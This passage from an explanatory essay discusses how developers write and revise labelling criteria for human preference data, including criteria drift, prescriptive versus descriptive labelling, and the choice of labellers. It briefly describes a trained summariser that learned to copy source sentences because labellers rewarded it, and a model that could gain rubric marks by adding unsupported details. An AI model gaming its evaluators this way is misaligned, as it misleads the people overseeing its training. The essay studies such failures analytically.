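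Answering follow-up questions takes the user's time. Malaviya and colleagues' requests had about nine follow-up questions each, and few people would answer nine questions to find out about coffee. Most of those questions probably aren't worth asking, because the answers would change the wording of the completion but not which completion is best. For the hospital letter, the assistant only needs to ask whether the summary is for the user or for their doctor, and it can skip even that if the user has already mentioned being a doctor.

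Labellers then need a criterion for when the model should ask a clarifying question. Under InstructGPT's instructions, asking for clarification counted as helpful when a request was too confusing to answer. The request to summarise the letter isn't confusing, though, and a labeller may well prefer a finished summary to a question. If labellers usually do, training will teach the model to guess who the reader is. A developer who wants the model to ask has to tell labellers when a question is better than an answer, for example when two likely readers would need different summaries and a wrong guess could leave a patient taking the wrong tablets.

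## Why the criteria are hard to write before any outputs have been seen

A developer who knows that a summary is for a family doctor can ask labellers to check that it opens with the outstanding actions. But knowing who the reader is isn't enough to predict everything that could go wrong with the summary, and the developer can't warn labellers about a fault that nobody has thought of.

Developers collect comparisons partly to get around this problem, because people can often tell which of two attempts is better without being able to define what makes an attempt good. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers stated a goal in ordinary language, showed people clips of a program attempting it, and trained the program on which clips they preferred. Nobody had to turn the goal into a formula. But labellers who rely only on their own sense of quality will judge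 by different standards, so the developer still has to define what makes an attempt good if the comparisons are to be consistent.

### A model that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues had this problem when they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They told labellers that a good summary "is useful and a good summary in general", accurately states the important points and makes sense on its own. A bad summary includes information that isn't in the text or, for news, quotations that don't appear there word for word. The researchers also supplied about 100 example comparisons of their own, but their instructions didn't mention copying.

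The researchers call their models "smart copiers". After training on 60,000 human labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It was selective about what it copied. About 28% of its Reddit summaries began with the same three words as the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello".

Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, by a majority vote of three. If the researchers had looked only at these figures, they would have concluded that the training had worked. They warn that testing a model on the same labellers who trained it is "perilous", because it shows only that the model has learned what those labellers reward. They discovered the extent of the copying by measuring how much of each summary came from the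 source. Even simpler copying, taking just the first three sentences of the text, beat the trained model on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

Summarisation researchers were familiar with copying, and earlier systems had special components for it. But people seldom copy from a text when they summarise it. Only 0.6% of the human-written Reddit summaries began with the first three words of the post. Someone who pictures a human-written summary while drafting instructions therefore has little reason to forbid copying.

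### Why labellers rewarded the copying

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The starting model sometimes copied, and labellers who had been told to penalise inaccuracy chose the copied summaries because they were accurate. Training then made copying more common. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that the copying model was accurate on 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries was accurate on 8 and 19 respectively, and often swapped names or merged unrelated sentences. Labellers may have been right to prefer summaries that were dull but accurate.

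The researchers didn't think this could explain why labellers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Their second explanation is that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, because that takes much less time than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful. They collected labels continuously while the model trained, which made quality control harder, and they failed to notice this shortcut.

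The agreement rates fit the idea that labellers had a standard of their own. The researchers measured agreement on the summaries and on a simpler task, in which people chose the most positive of four continuations of a story. The kappas below assume that people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time:

| Who is compared | Positive continuations | Kappa | Reddit summaries | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
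| Two labellers | 38% (±2) | 0.17 | 46% (±2) | 0.28 |
| An author and a labeller | 44% (±5) | 0.25 | 38% (±5) | 0.17 |
| Two authors | 62% (±5) | 0.49 | 61% (±5) | 0.48 |

If labellers had the same standard as the authors but applied it less carefully, a labeller should agree with an author more often than with another labeller, because only one person in the pair is careless. This happened with the story continuations. With the summaries, labellers agreed with each other more often than with the authors, as we would expect if they shared a standard that the authors didn't. The difference of 8 points isn't large compared with the margins of error, so this is only weak evidence. If the labellers did share a different standard, collecting more labels for each summary wouldn't have helped, because a majority vote would have favoured that standard even more strongly.

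Later evidence complicates the second explanation. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers can have good reasons to prefer the opening sentences of a news article to the publisher's highlights, and Ziegler's labellers may have had good reasons too. On Reddit posts, however, copied openings did poorly with Stiennon's labellers, but Ziegler's labellers preferred them to the posters' own summaries for 97% of posts. Part of this reversal may be because Stiennon and colleagues had removed very short human-written summaries, which tended to be bad.

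The two explanations call for different remedies. If labellers were following the instructions, adding a sentence about copying would have changed their choices. If they were saving time, they might have ignored the new sentence too, and the researchers would have needed better checks on the labellers' work.

### How the next project prepared its labellers

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labellers to do the same, discussed the cases in which they disagreed, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group. When they later asked for separate marks on news summaries, they also ran a small trial to catch remaining points of confusion.

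Even then, the researchers didn't regard the written criteria as complete. They told labellers they would learn how to trade one quality off against another through practice and feedback. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and sometimes talked through disagreements by video. So the labellers learned part of the definition from worked cases rather than from the written instructions.

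The researchers also watched for "labeller drift", a gradual change in labellers' standards. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from an imitation-trained model. If labellers had started choosing the human-written ones at a different rate, the researchers would have known that something was changing. The rate stayed roughly constant. This check takes little work, but it would miss a change that affected only other kinds of summary, or two changes that cancelled out.

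Labellers in this project agreed with researchers much more often, with a kappa of about 0.5 compared with 0.17 in the earlier study, although the labellers in the two studies judged different summaries. Training on human feedback also no longer produced a model that mostly copied. The share of word pairs in a Reddit summary that also appeared in the post, in the same order, fell from 49% to 46% after this training for the larger model and rose from 49% to 53% for the smaller one.

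The better criteria may not explain this, because the published excerpt from the new instructions doesn't mention copying either. One of the six qualities it lists is whether the summary is written in the same style as the post, and a copied sentence fully meets that criterion.

The researchers also used larger models, collected labels in batches, filtered the posts and started from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. This last change could account for most of the drop in copying, because when Ziegler and colleagues tried the same starting point, their model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news after training on human feedback. The higher agreement more likely came from the work with labellers, but nobody can tell how much of it came from clearer criteria and how much from feedback, practice or selection. To find out, one could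 give two similar groups of labellers the same pairs of summaries, with the old instructions for one group and the new ones for the other.

### Practice before the real labelling

Hagendorff and Fabi built on these two projects and proposed a stricter procedure in which labellers judge accuracy, coverage, condensation and fluency, each explained by a few example questions. They included condensation because length had affected the earlier results so much. As an alternative, they suggested asking how good a summary is for its length.

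Labellers would then practise on summaries chosen to be tricky, such as wordy, oversimplified, biased or entirely copied ones, and get feedback after each. They could start the real work only after rating at least ten adequately, perhaps within one point of an expert's mark on a six-point scale. The rule also needs a limit on failures, because someone who picked marks at random could eventually get ten passes. If the experts used all six marks equally often, that person would pass 44% of the trials and reach ten passes after about 23 trials on average.

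Hagendorff and Fabi would first refine the criteria until experts agreed with each other often enough, then try them on a small group of labellers, and recruit the rest only once that group agreed with the experts. This order is sensible, because labellers can't reliably learn a standard that the experts don't agree on. But a target for agreement could add to the pressure to conform that Hagendorff and Fabi warn about. Experts could also reach the target by dropping whichever criteria cause the most argument, even if those matter most to the reader.

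Hagendorff and Fabi didn't test their procedure, which also depends on knowing the likely faults in advance. They could suggest practising on copied summaries because Ziegler and colleagues had already trained a model that copied, but a new task will have faults nobody has listed yet.

### Criteria that change during grading

People who write their own criteria have the same difficulty, even when they don't have to explain them to anyone else. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for how a person's criteria change as they grade outputs.

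In this study, nine people who build software with language models tried a tool called EvalGen. They had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of automatic checks for outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now long out of date. The model had to pick up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and write a sentence about each one, without extracting hashtags. Most participants started from criteria that a language model suggested, removed some and added one or two of their own. They then gave outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool searched for checks that matched their grades.

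The researchers saw two kinds of drift among the nine participants. Five wanted to add a criterion when they came across a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted a criterion they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output in which the model had extracted something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns.

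Grading also exposed ambiguities in criteria that had seemed clear. All the participants wanted outputs without hashtags. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't extract Nike at all. Another was happy for the model to extract Nike without the hash sign. Both got the same automatic check, which looked for the hash sign and so suited only the second person. One participant who had been unsure about hashtags said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

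Another participant twice failed outputs they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Someone who changes their mind halfway through grading 50 outputs can either keep applying a rule they no longer believe in, or switch and leave a set of grades that follows two different rules.

A study of nine people working on one task for less than an hour can show that drift happens, but not how common it is. Most of them were also using a prompt that the researchers had written, so some of the drift may have come from getting to know an unfamiliar task. *Who Validates the Validators?* argues that criteria probably wouldn't settle even if people had longer, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them and new outputs would prompt new changes. It compares this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes their students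 make. But a teacher who sets the same exam for the fifth time probably changes the scheme much less than in the first year, so the comparison also suggests that criteria could become more stable when the task stays the same.

### What people can write in advance

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2026), separated the criteria people write before seeing any outputs from those they write afterwards. Its participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such experts' help. Each participant read a prompt, such as a request for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three models' answers and could change or add to their list.

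Criteria drift appeared here too, but the experts wrote many of their most demanding criteria before they saw an answer. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre and protein. Teachers wanted answers to give the standard form of a quadratic equation, or to name the student's exact mistake. The experts drew these requirements from their knowledge of nutrition and teaching, so they didn't need to see a bad answer first.

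After reading the answers, experts tended to write criteria in response to errors, and the other participants in response to gaps. Both groups' criteria, and those that language models wrote for the same tasks, also became more alike, because all were now written in response to the same three answers. Szymanski and colleagues warn that such criteria may end up fitted to flawed answers, especially if language models write them. The study had no group that got extra time without seeing answers, so some revisions may have come from having longer to think.

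Some criteria are harder to write in advance than others. A doctor can specify beforehand that a summary must give the reason for stopping a drug, because the reader needs that reason to make a decision. The doctor would find it much harder to anticipate the odd ways a model might technically meet this requirement and still fail the reader.

Applying draft criteria to real text also helps people word them. In *iRULER* (2026), participants wrote rubrics for judging writing and tried them on samples, which helped them find logical flaws and sharpen their descriptions of each level. After looking at examples, users in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) often made their criteria more specific, for example by defining what counted as an inclusive email, but some broadened them to allow for more cultural practices.

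### Working out the criteria from finished labels

Developers can also infer labellers' criteria from their choices. The simplest way is to count how often labellers chose the completion with more of some property that a program can measure. Stiennon and colleagues did this for copying. When both summaries came from their smaller imitation-trained model, labellers chose the one that copied more 58% of the time (±1 point), and the researchers did so 62% of the time (±4 points). When both came from the larger model trained on human feedback, labellers chose the one that copied more 53% of the time (±2 points), which is close to chance.

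The researchers were not trying to reward copying. Copied text was probably more accurate when a weak model wrote the summaries, and that advantage probably mattered less once the model could paraphrase properly. This would fit the first of Ziegler's two explanations.

This method can only test properties somebody has thought of, so it would probably have missed copying if nobody had suspected it. Some newer methods search for the criteria instead. Inverse Constitutional AI has a language model suggest principles that might explain the recorded choices, and keeps the principles that best reproduce those choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* looks for features that distinguish chosen completions from rejected ones and describes them in words.

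*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) starts from the comments that experts write on particular passages. A comment gives at least part of the reason for a judgement, which a bare choice doesn't. If a draft criterion repeatedly picks out passages where the expert had a different concern, the method narrows the criterion. It tries to repair existing criteria before adding new ones, but it will add one to cover a recurring concern.

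Criteria derived from finished data require careful interpretation for three reasons. First, two properties may nearly always occur together. If longer summaries always contain more details, the labels can't show whether people wanted the details or the length, and the developer needs new pairs in which only one of them varies. Second, opposite preferences can cancel out. If half the labellers always choose the longer summary and half always choose the shorter one, the overall rate is 50% and length appears not to matter, although it decided every choice. Analysing each labeller separately would reveal this. Third, these methods show what labellers did, including any shortcuts they took. If Ziegler's labellers were looking for copied sentences to save time, the analysis would show a preference for copied sentences, and the developer would still have to decide whether to write that preference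 into the criteria or train labellers not to apply it.

### A procedure for revising the criteria

Some criteria can be written early, others emerge only from looking at outputs, and labels collected under different criteria don't belong together. A developer can deal with all three by working in rounds:

1. Write down what the intended reader needs before looking at any outputs, and keep this list.
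2. Run a pilot. The developers and a few labellers separately judge perhaps 50 pairs and note the reason for each choice. The pairs should come from several models, and some should contain planted errors.
3. Discuss the disagreements, and sort out which are slips and which come from a missing or unclear criterion.
4. Write the criteria, with an example on each side of any boundary that caused trouble.
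5. Test them on fresh pairs, with people who judge separately and took no part in the discussion.
6. Freeze the criteria as a numbered version and record the version with every label.
7. When something has to change, issue a new version and relabel the comparisons that the change affects.

Suppose the developer is collecting comparisons of hospital letter summaries for family doctors. In the pilot, some summaries list all the patient's drugs on one line, with the word "held" after ramipril. This is accurate, but a doctor who skims the line could take it for a list of current drugs. Nobody had thought to rule out this format, and half the people in the pilot don't notice the problem. After discussing it, they add a criterion that stopped drugs must appear separately from current ones.

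Step 5 needs fresh pairs because people remember what they decided about the old ones. The test also needs to be large. With 100 pairs and 75% agreement, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 70% to 80%, the developer needs roughly 300 pairs under the old criteria and 300 under the new ones.

Freezing a version of the criteria solves the problem of the participant who graded against their own judgement to stay consistent. A labeller who becomes unhappy with a criterion can flag it, finish the batch under the current version and leave the change for the next. Each completed batch then follows one set of rules.

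Relabelling is manageable if the change is narrow. In the hospital example, the new criterion matters mainly when one summary mixes stopped and current drugs and the other doesn't. If 1,200 of the 10,000 pairs are like this, labellers can leave most of the other 8,800 alone. Relabelling a small random sample of those is still worthwhile, in case the change affects more pairs than the developer assumed. A change to a broad criterion, such as a new definition of "helpful", could affect nearly every pair, so settling broad criteria in the pilot takes much less work than changing them later.

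At some point the developer has to stop revising the criteria. If labellers go through 100 fresh pairs without needing a new criterion, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of similar pairs would require one. Similar pairs are those with outputs from the same models on the same kind of source. *Who Validates the Validators?* points out that any change to the model or the prompt can set off drift again. Training on the labels changes the model, so each round of training is a reason to run a small new pilot.

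### Whether revised criteria only fit the current model

A serious objection to this is that people who revise their criteria after reading a model's outputs may just be adjusting them to that model's habits. The participants who went from requiring all proper nouns to requiring most of them had learned what GPT-3.5 Turbo could manage, but nothing new about what a user of the list would need. Another participant in that study said they would look at how long the outputs were before deciding which lengths were unusual. With a limit chosen this way, a model would pass even if all its summaries were twice as long as the reader wants.

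Fitted criteria can also be too narrow. A developer who has just seen a model copy whole sentences will write a rule against copying, and may give less thought to bad paraphrasing, which that model rarely does. But labellers who follow the rule will push the model towards paraphrasing, and it will then start making mistakes that the criteria barely cover.

The objection is right about some revisions but not others. The developer can ask whether the intended reader would want the change even if this model had never made the mistake. The rule about stopped drugs passes this test, since mixing them with current drugs could mislead a doctor no matter who wrote the summary. Relaxing "give the reason for every change in medication" to "for most changes" because the model often omits them would fail it. Whether the rule about proper nouns passes depends on who or what uses the list. Someone who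 skims it can ignore a stray word, but a program that looks up every item in an encyclopedia may not be able to. A ban on copying also has to be justified by what the reader needs. A copied sentence may waste space in a short summary of a Reddit post, but a lawyer may need a contract clause in its exact words.

The list from step 1 makes this test easier to apply, because it records what the developer thought the reader needed, before any model had influenced that view. Changes that relax something on the list deserve more suspicion than changes that add to it. Using outputs from several models, some with planted errors, also shows the developer faults that the current model doesn't have.

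*RARE* (2026) describes a training method that fits its criteria to the current outputs. When every output for a request gets full marks on some criteria, a language model compares the outputs, looks for real differences in quality and replaces those criteria with new ones. The method does this because identical scores give the model being trained no information about which output is better. But a criterion that every output meets may still be essential. If all the summaries of a hospital letter are accurate and accuracy is dropped from the rubric, the model could learn to gain marks for coverage by adding details that aren't in the letter. A developer who uses such a method can keep the retired criteria as a separate check and bring one back as soon as outputs begin to fail it.

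Refusing to revise the criteria wouldn't avoid the problem either, because someone who writes criteria without seeing any outputs fits them to the outputs they imagine. Ziegler and colleagues wrote instructions that would have worked reasonably well for choosing between summaries written by people, but then used them on a model that copied sentences from the source text.

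## Whether labellers should apply a rule or give their own opinion

Freezing the criteria only works if labellers know they are supposed to apply them. An instruction to "choose the better summary" could mean choosing the one that better fits the developer's definition or the one the labeller would rather read.

Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, the developer writes one view of the right answer into the guidelines, and labellers apply it whether or not they share it. In descriptive labelling, labellers give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. For example, a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people differ over what counts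 as hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general, but they argue that anyone creating a dataset should choose one and say which.

### An experiment with three sets of instructions

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had 60 people in the UK label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They divided them into three groups, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups saw the same posts in the same order, with different instructions:

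| Group | Question | Further instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Disregard what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Disregard your own feelings and use the detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |

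Fleiss' kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance when there are more than two labellers. Labellers in the descriptive group agreed with each other about 73% of the time, as did the Reddit labellers, but the descriptive group's kappa is far below the Reddit labellers' 0.46. The published figures imply that about 80% of the descriptive group's labels were the same answer, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 67% of the time.

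The control group had a definition to apply, yet its members agreed with each other no more than the people giving their own opinions did, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The control group had probably fallen back on their own views. A developer who adds a one-sentence definition to the instructions may therefore wrongly believe that labellers are applying a rule.

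The contrast is probably sharper than it would be on ordinary data, because the researchers chose only posts that had split three earlier labellers two to one. The 93.7% figure shows only that people applied the guidelines in the same way. Checking whether they applied them as intended would require comparing their labels with those of the people who wrote the guidelines.

### What high agreement means under each aim

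When labellers apply a rule, any disagreement means that somebody misapplied it or that the rule is unclear or incomplete. The developer can correct the label or rewrite the rule, which should raise agreement. Agreement is then a useful but noisy measure of quality.

In descriptive labelling, a kappa of 0.20 shows that labellers' opinions differ. Röttger and colleagues say that agreement can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well labellers worked. A kappa of 0.78 would be just as hard to interpret, since it might mean that the public shares a view or that the developer recruited twenty similar people.

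Removing labellers to raise agreement can also hide real differences in preference. Suppose that 30 of 100 labellers consistently prefer shorter summaries and the other 70 prefer longer ones. A developer who removes everyone who usually votes against the majority will lose all 30. Agreement will rise to nearly 100%, and the dataset will no longer show that anyone preferred short summaries. Stiennon and colleagues kept the labellers who agreed with the researchers often enough, which makes sense if the researchers' judgement is the rule, but the same screening would bias a survey of what Reddit users like.

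Detailed guidelines can have a similar effect, as in the study of television violence that Kraus and Kroll recount. If a developer wants to know what office workers consider a good meeting summary but gives labellers thirty pages of definitions, the labels will mostly reflect the developer's own view.

### Matching the instructions to the use

Suppose a news agency's house style requires summaries to name the source of every claim and forbids exclamation marks. The agency should have labellers apply that style regardless of their own preferences. Likewise, a bank with a legal duty to state the risks of an investment should have labellers apply that requirement. Such rules can take a lot of work to write. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, were 300 pages long, and Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave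 room for interpretation.

The developer of an app that summarises discussions for the general public wants people to find the summaries useful, but can only guess which ones they would choose. Kraus and Kroll argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, the labels should represent those users' preferences. The developer's colleagues, or crowd workers who have never used such an app, may have different preferences.

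Many products need both kinds of label. The news agency could have editors check each summary against the house style, then ask readers which of the passing summaries they prefer. This works because each group answers one clear question.

If the agency instead asks everyone to choose "the better summary for our readers", each labeller has to guess whether to apply the house style or give their own opinion. Suppose summary A is lively but breaks the house style, and summary B is dull but follows it. Labellers who think they should apply the style all choose B, and 80% of those who think they should give their opinion choose A. If half the labellers give their opinion, A gets 40% of the votes and loses. If three quarters do, A gets 60% and wins. The style and the labellers' tastes are the same in both cases, so the winner depends on how many labellers read the instruction each way. The agency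 can't separate the two kinds of vote afterwards unless the labellers recorded how they had read it.

Röttger and colleagues call it an "undesirable middle ground" when a dataset doesn't clearly ask labellers either to apply a rule or to give their own opinion. They found this in two of the 11 abusive language datasets they reviewed. One of the two gave labellers 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, but a criterion such as using a "problematic" hashtag leaves the labeller to decide what is problematic.

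Preference data can have the same fault. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about their training, quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic's researchers collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness: "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". The researchers hoped this would give them diverse data. Their approach is close to descriptive labelling, but "harmless" also sounds like a standard set by someone else, and some workers may have tried to guess it.

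### How the choice of labellers changes the result

When a developer asks for opinions, the labellers decide what counts as a good completion, rather than the instructions. Replacing one group of labellers with another can then change the result as much as rewriting the criteria. Who the labellers are also matters when they apply a rule, because they use their own judgement wherever the rule is incomplete. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend a diverse group for both kinds of labelling.

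PRISM, in which some people gave conflicting scores to the same answer, is a large descriptive project. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers without guidelines on what makes one good. The models date from 2023 or earlier and are obsolete, but the dataset is still useful for studying how people differ. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it to study personalised training because few other datasets link ratings to such detailed profiles of the people who gave them.

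The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among people in the US, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among people in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since the ranking of the top ten also varied a great deal between random samples of 100 people. People in different places also ask about different things, which affects how well a model does. But Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed among people who had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

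They also simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the US sample, picked the model that each group rated highest on average, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that other people liked less. Groups of 100 men chose worse for the whole population than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white people chose slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the people who saw it alongside three others, though this was well above the 25% expected by chance.

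In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who rated answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities. They then trained models on different groups' labels. The answers came from an older model without safety filtering, so many were likely objectionable. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did.

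These percentages probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, because they come from a type of regression that normally estimates odds. If so, the differences are smaller than they sound. Where a white participant had a 50% chance of rating an answer above some point on the scale, a Black participant would have a 59% chance. Where a woman had a 50% chance of rating an answer above some level of toxicity, a man would have a 45% chance.

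People in the same group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A developer who knows someone's group can therefore predict little about how that person will rate a particular answer.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven base models. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' improved emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points, and training on white instead of Black participants' ratings improved it by 4.7 points. Training on women's instead of men's ratings improved the result for toxicity by 3.4 points. In each case, the better result came from the group that had rated the answers more severely. These results show that the choice of labellers affects the trained model. They don't show whether any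 group would be happier with the model trained on its own ratings, which researchers could test by having each group compare the models.

Labellers' backgrounds don't always matter this much. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people, mostly in the US and UK, chose the preferable of two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten people judging each scenario. People of different ages and genders chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. These rates are averages, so groups could still have differed over particular scenarios. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume demographic quotas will capture the differences that matter, especially when the content isn't about identity or politics.

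A varied group of labellers also needs varied completions to choose from. According to Ali and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that the outputs of 21 models reflected much less variation in preferences than 15,000 people in five countries expressed. If every completion offers the same cautious, balanced answer, labellers who want a blunt one can't show it, however many of them are recruited.

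*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends choosing labellers the way survey researchers choose respondents. The developer defines the population the product is for, sets quotas for its main groups, and weights the answers to correct any imbalance the quotas leave. For example, if people over 60 make up 20% of users but only 5% of labellers, their choices each get a weight of 4 and everyone else's get about 0.84. A careless older labeller therefore counts nearly five times as much as a careless younger one. Weighting also can't represent a group with no labellers, and none of the Reddit labellers who answered the survey were over 60.

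Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing the spread of opinion on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of people. They cite a study in which 641 people labelled toxicity in only 15 posts. Few developers could afford this for 60,000 comparisons, but they could do it for a small sample to learn where people disagree.

### Comparing public opinion with a written rule

A developer can check a written rule by asking the public for their opinions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. Participants didn't read the Spec. Each ranked four completions for each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI chose prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the ideal answer.

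The researchers then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same completions. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is encouraging for such contested prompts, but it doesn't directly measure support for the Spec. OpenAI calls the Spec "inherently underspecified", so a different model might have interpreted it differently and ranked the completions in another order. The model had also been trained on data related to human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's choices regardless of the Spec's content. The figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which participants agreed with each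 other. If that was also about 80%, the model's rankings matched a typical person's about as well as another person's would.

OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec, then adopted some and deferred or rejected others. Part of its reasoning was that participants had judged single answers without considering what might happen if a model behaved that way with millions of people, for example in political persuasion. That is a fair reason not to adopt every majority preference. But the company made the final decision, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant.

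### Who decides when people disagree

Developers have good reasons to want a written rule. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and as a public reference that outsiders can criticise. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that when labelling guidelines state a belief, people can read it and object to it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers also record which guidelines each label rests on, which most projects don't do. If most of the disputed labels on summaries of hospital letters rested on the rule about stopped drugs, for example, the developer would know which rule to rewrite.

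Other researchers would keep the variation between people. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that this variation reflects the diversity of human values and should be preserved for its own sake, even if it doesn't improve a model's performance. The paper accepts that some situations need a single decision, and suggests doing what courts do, which is to issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. A developer could likewise train on one answer and keep a record of who disagreed and why.

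Critics reply to the developers that a written rule lets whoever writes it decide the disagreement, rather than resolving it. Chalkidis concludes that development teams most likely chose the objectives in all six model families he examined, acting for their companies and without wider consultation. Ali and colleagues say that training a model on fixed written principles bypasses human disagreement and risks imposing a narrow set of values. Chalkidis also cites Buyl and colleagues, who argue that current methods leave too much unexamined discretion to the people and models that judge completions. So where a rule is vague, labellers still settle part of the disagreement themselves.

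This criticism is right that the developer holds the power, but dropping the rule wouldn't change that. In a descriptive project, the developer still decides whom to ask, which completions to show them and how to combine their answers, and outsiders may find these decisions harder to see than a written rule. Changing who writes the rule is more promising. Chalkidis describes an experiment in which about 1,000 US adults contributed to a set of principles. A model trained on these principles was less socially biased on many measures than one trained on Anthropic's own. This shows that a rule with public input can work, though most of the model's users have no say when the contributors all come from one country.

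### What developers disclose about labellers and instructions

Outsiders can only judge these choices if developers publish them. Chalkidis put ten questions to the public documents on GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, including who set the objectives, how the company hired and trained its labellers, and what it did with their answers. Most of what he found comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023:

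| Model family | What early documents disclose about labellers | What later documents add |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | About 40 contractors, their demographics, screening and full guidelines | Nothing further on hiring or training |
| Claude | US crowd workers, their demographics and excerpts from the instructions | Outside platforms manage the workers |
| Llama | Multi-step tests of labellers, but not their number or backgrounds | Nothing further on hiring or training |
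| Gemini | Diversity considered for some data collection | Nothing further on hiring or training |
| Gemma and Qwen | Nothing on hiring or training | Qwen 2.5 names six labelling criteria |

The early disclosures help readers consider whether the labellers resembled the intended users. About half of the GPT contractors lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the US, and three quarters were under 35. The Claude workers all lived in the US, and 68% were white. The GPT paper is the only one that shared its complete guidelines. Anthropic is the only one of the five companies that has released preference data from these projects, about 160,000 comparisons.

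Commercial secrecy may explain part of the decline. Chalkidis also suggests that companies now focus on reasoning and new capabilities, that they may have little new to report about human feedback, and that they increasingly train on text and judgements from models. He is a single researcher working from public documents up to 2025, and a company may well screen and train its labellers carefully without writing about it. Even then, without documentation, someone who reuses the company's preference data or relies on its model can't tell whether the labels reflect a policy, the opinions of a particular group, or a mixture of the two.

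A published rule such as the Model Spec only partly fills this gap, because it describes how the model should behave, not who judged the completions or what they thought their task was. Most of the missing information would fit on a page: the exact question labellers saw, whether they were to apply a rule or give an opinion, whom the developer recruited and rejected, and how many people judged each item. The individual labels would take more space, but publishing them is feasible, and HelpSteer2 has since done so.

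## One overall preference or a separate score for each criterion

After telling labellers whether to apply a rule or give their own opinion, a developer has to choose a format for their answers. Labellers can choose between two completions, give each completion an overall score, score it separately on each criterion, or describe what is wrong with it. The format determines who decides how to weigh the criteria against each other, and when.

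### Four ways to record the same judgement

In the flea post, summary A wrongly says that fleas are becoming resistant to Comfortis, and summary B leaves out that Comfortis works. Suppose a labeller thinks A's mistake is worse. Here is how that opinion might look in each format:

| Format | Possible answer | What it loses | Who settles the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choice | B is better | The reason, and whether either summary is any good | The labeller, in each comparison |
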